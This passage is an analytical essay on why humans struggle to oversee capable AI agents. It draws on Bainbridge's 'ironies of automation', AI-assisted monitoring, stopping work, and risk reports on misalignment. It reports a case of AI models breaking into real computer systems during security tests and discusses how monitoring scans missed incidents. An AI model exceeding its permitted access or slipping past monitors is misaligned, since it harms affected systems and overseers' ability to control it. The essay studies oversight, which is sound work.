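To do this, the operator needs to know what correct behaviour looks like at each moment, which takes special training or special displays. Bainbridge also pointed out that if people can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than they can, using more factors and more exact criteria. So nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge at "some meta-level" whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement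 should settle a disagreement. Bainbridge concluded that the operator had been given "an impossible task".

Suppose an agent chooses the better of two designs 98% of the time, an overseer does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 11.6% of all cases, with the agent right in 9.8% and the overseer in 1.8%, so the agent will be right in about five disagreements out of six. Always overruling the agent would therefore make the software worse, but an overseer who always defers to it contributes nothing. With enough practice she might improve to 95%, but the agent would still be right in nearly three-quarters of their disagreements.

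She can still help if she can tell which disagreements to take seriously. An objection based on three invoices she knows are wrong deserves more weight than a feeling that the code looks odd. But people don't seem to be good at this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, although most of the experiments predate today's language models and many used much simpler systems.

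Margondai and colleagues also argue that AI has overtaken experts mainly on bounded tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and that people are still better at genuinely new problems and at knowing when they are wrong. Much of their evidence for these human advantages comes from tests between 2023 and 2025, and they say the advantages have been shrinking. Even professional testers are having trouble measuring what AI can do. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities used in AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

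The software team therefore faces Bainbridge's problem in practice. The overseers might avoid it by judging results instead of decisions, having other AI systems do the checking, or stopping the work when in doubt.

### Judging the results

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Perhaps none of the four can tell whether an agent has chosen the best way to store prices. But if a customer moves from a $20 plan to a $30 plan exactly halfway through the month, any of them can work out that the bill should be $25. They don't need to know how the agent made its decision, or to keep up with it while it works.

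Some problems are visible only in results. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups of people, which an overseer has to assess across many decisions.

However, results can come too late, and a good result can have several causes. Managers at Duke thought Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved sepsis care. Royer notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the nurses' phone calls, which kept reminding doctors about sepsis. If so, patients might have done just as well with a worse program, and no one could have told from the results that it was worse. An agent can also get the right answer by luck, as one did in the laboratory when it used one typical fly to stand for all of them.

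Judging by results also works best on a limited kind of task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have made progress in research where success is easy to verify, but that such tests cover only narrow tasks. Similarly, the software team can check a bill with a calculator, but it can't tell today whether the agent's design will make the program hard to change in two years.

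### Using AI to check AI

Bainbridge expected machines to do much of the monitoring, because studies of attention had shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. She suggested giving operators automatic alarms, and if necessary "alarms on alarms". She also asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working.

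Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when it looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. But the agent had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing files for METR, and these contained a fourth incident.

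The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. At one minute each, a person would need more than 75 working years to review them, so people couldn't have done this without AI. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A scan that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

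Nothing had shown that the first search was incomplete, and Anthropic found out only because it needed the files for something else. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions another failure that the company hadn't noticed earlier, an eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological dangers.

Even with AI checkers, people have to decide what to check and test the checkers with known errors. This takes less time than reviewing every decision, and someone who can't program as well as the agent may still be able to do it. She might know, for example, that no checker has processed an invoice in the company's new currency. But if she can't judge whether an agent's design is sound, she can't judge whether a checker has assessed it correctly either, though she can look more closely where two checkers disagree.

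### Stopping the work

An overseer can stop an AI agent without being a better programmer than it is. She can halt the work because refund requests have doubled, or because two checkers disagree, even if she doesn't know which checker is right.

Whether this is a real option depends on the work. Bainbridge pointed out that some processes are too complex or costly to shut down, and that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. If a failure would happen too fast for a person to respond, the process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

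The software team can stop its agents for a week with little disruption. If the company later has agents answer its customers, collect its payments and repair its software, stopping them might mean closing the business for the day. An overseer with a vague suspicion would hesitate to do that. The company would have gradually given up this protection without anyone deciding to.

Bainbridge also argued that if people are to keep checking the computer's decisions, it has to use methods they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if those aren't the most technically efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace the steps back to see where the disagreement starts. The software team could limit its agents to designs that all four people understand, and accept slower or clumsier software in return. But checking also takes effort, and Bainbridge cites a study by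 Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

These answers don't resolve Bainbridge's objection for decisions whose results are late or hard to judge, in work that the company has to keep going. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may sometimes be unable to oversee an AI system, and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. More practice won't help an overseer much with such decisions. A company has to either keep these decisions away from its agents or admit that it is trusting the agents to get them right.

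### Safety that depends on limited ability

For the most serious dangers, the case that current models are safe rests partly on what the models can't yet do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines whether its models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, or acting on goals their developers didn't intend. The company rated this risk low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

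Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, though it acknowledges as a limitation that these abilities might be stronger than it believes. Its argument also relies on safeguards, but it says that in the worst case, where a model's misalignment is both unknown and pervasive, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only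 on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

By November METR had seen much more of Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Readers can check only part of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

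A wrong invoice does limited damage, and the software team may also be safe because of what its agents can't do. If the agents have never been able to move money or delete customers' accounts, a year without a disaster is poor evidence that the overseers would have prevented one. The copier technicians had a better test of their skill, because their machines broke and customers could see whether the repair had worked. When the team gives its agents a new power, the overseers will have to catch mistakes that were impossible before, and their past record won't show whether they can.

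### Skills a team could let go

Practice takes time from other work, so a team shouldn't try to preserve every skill. People have given up many skills without much regret. Plato objected that writing would weaken memory, but few people now wish writing had been rejected. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem solving. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

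The finding about older adults is weak evidence about skill at work, since healthier people may simply use more technology. The calculator studies are more relevant, but a calculator is almost always right, and the student still has to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might be different because it also takes over composing the answer. They present this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

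Whether a skill is safe to lose depends partly on how the tool fails. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If an agent makes a mistake in the grammar of a programming language, the program usually won't run, so the mistake is obvious. The four overseers could probably forget much of that grammar safely. If the agent misunderstands a billing rule, the program still runs but sends out wrong invoices, so they need to remember the rules. The accountants at AccComp lost a skill that was unsafe to lose, because they had no warning at first that they were leaving out a step.

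### Doing a task and judging it

Overseers might stop doing the work altogether if they could still judge it, as a restaurant critic judges food without running a kitchen. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should move from producing work to specifying what they want and verifying what they get. They say experiments support this shift, though the shift hardly shows in data on actual jobs. A company that makes the change also needs to know whether its people will still judge work well after several years of not doing it themselves.

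Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether the lessons from copier repair hold for AI agents, and the nearest evidence is mixed. The pilots in Casner's study could still fly the aircraft by hand but had more trouble recognising false instrument readings, so keeping the skill to do a task doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had an AI assistant fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors. That suggests people judge code less well if they haven't struggled with it, but these programmers were learning a new tool rather than giving up an old skill. The Duke nurses used their clinical expertise to decide how to present a warning, but they were still working as nurses.

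Whether these lessons hold probably depends on what the overseer has to judge. To see that an invoice is wrong, she needs to know the company's prices and plans. She could keep this knowledge fresh by working out a few bills by hand each month, without writing any code. To see that a proposed change to the billing program will make invoices wrong, she has to follow what the changed program would do. Diagnosing a fault is harder still, because she has to think of possible causes and know how to rule each one out.

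If Bainbridge was right that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback, an overseer might stay competent by diagnosing faults and then learning the right answers, even if she never built anything. Orr's technicians offer some support for this, since they were expert at diagnosing machines they hadn't designed. But they also took those machines apart and put them back together every day, which involves much more than reading and approving an agent's changes.

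A company with enough programmers could find out by randomly assigning half of them to write some code by hand each week and the other half to only review and diagnose, then giving everyone the same unaided test after a year.
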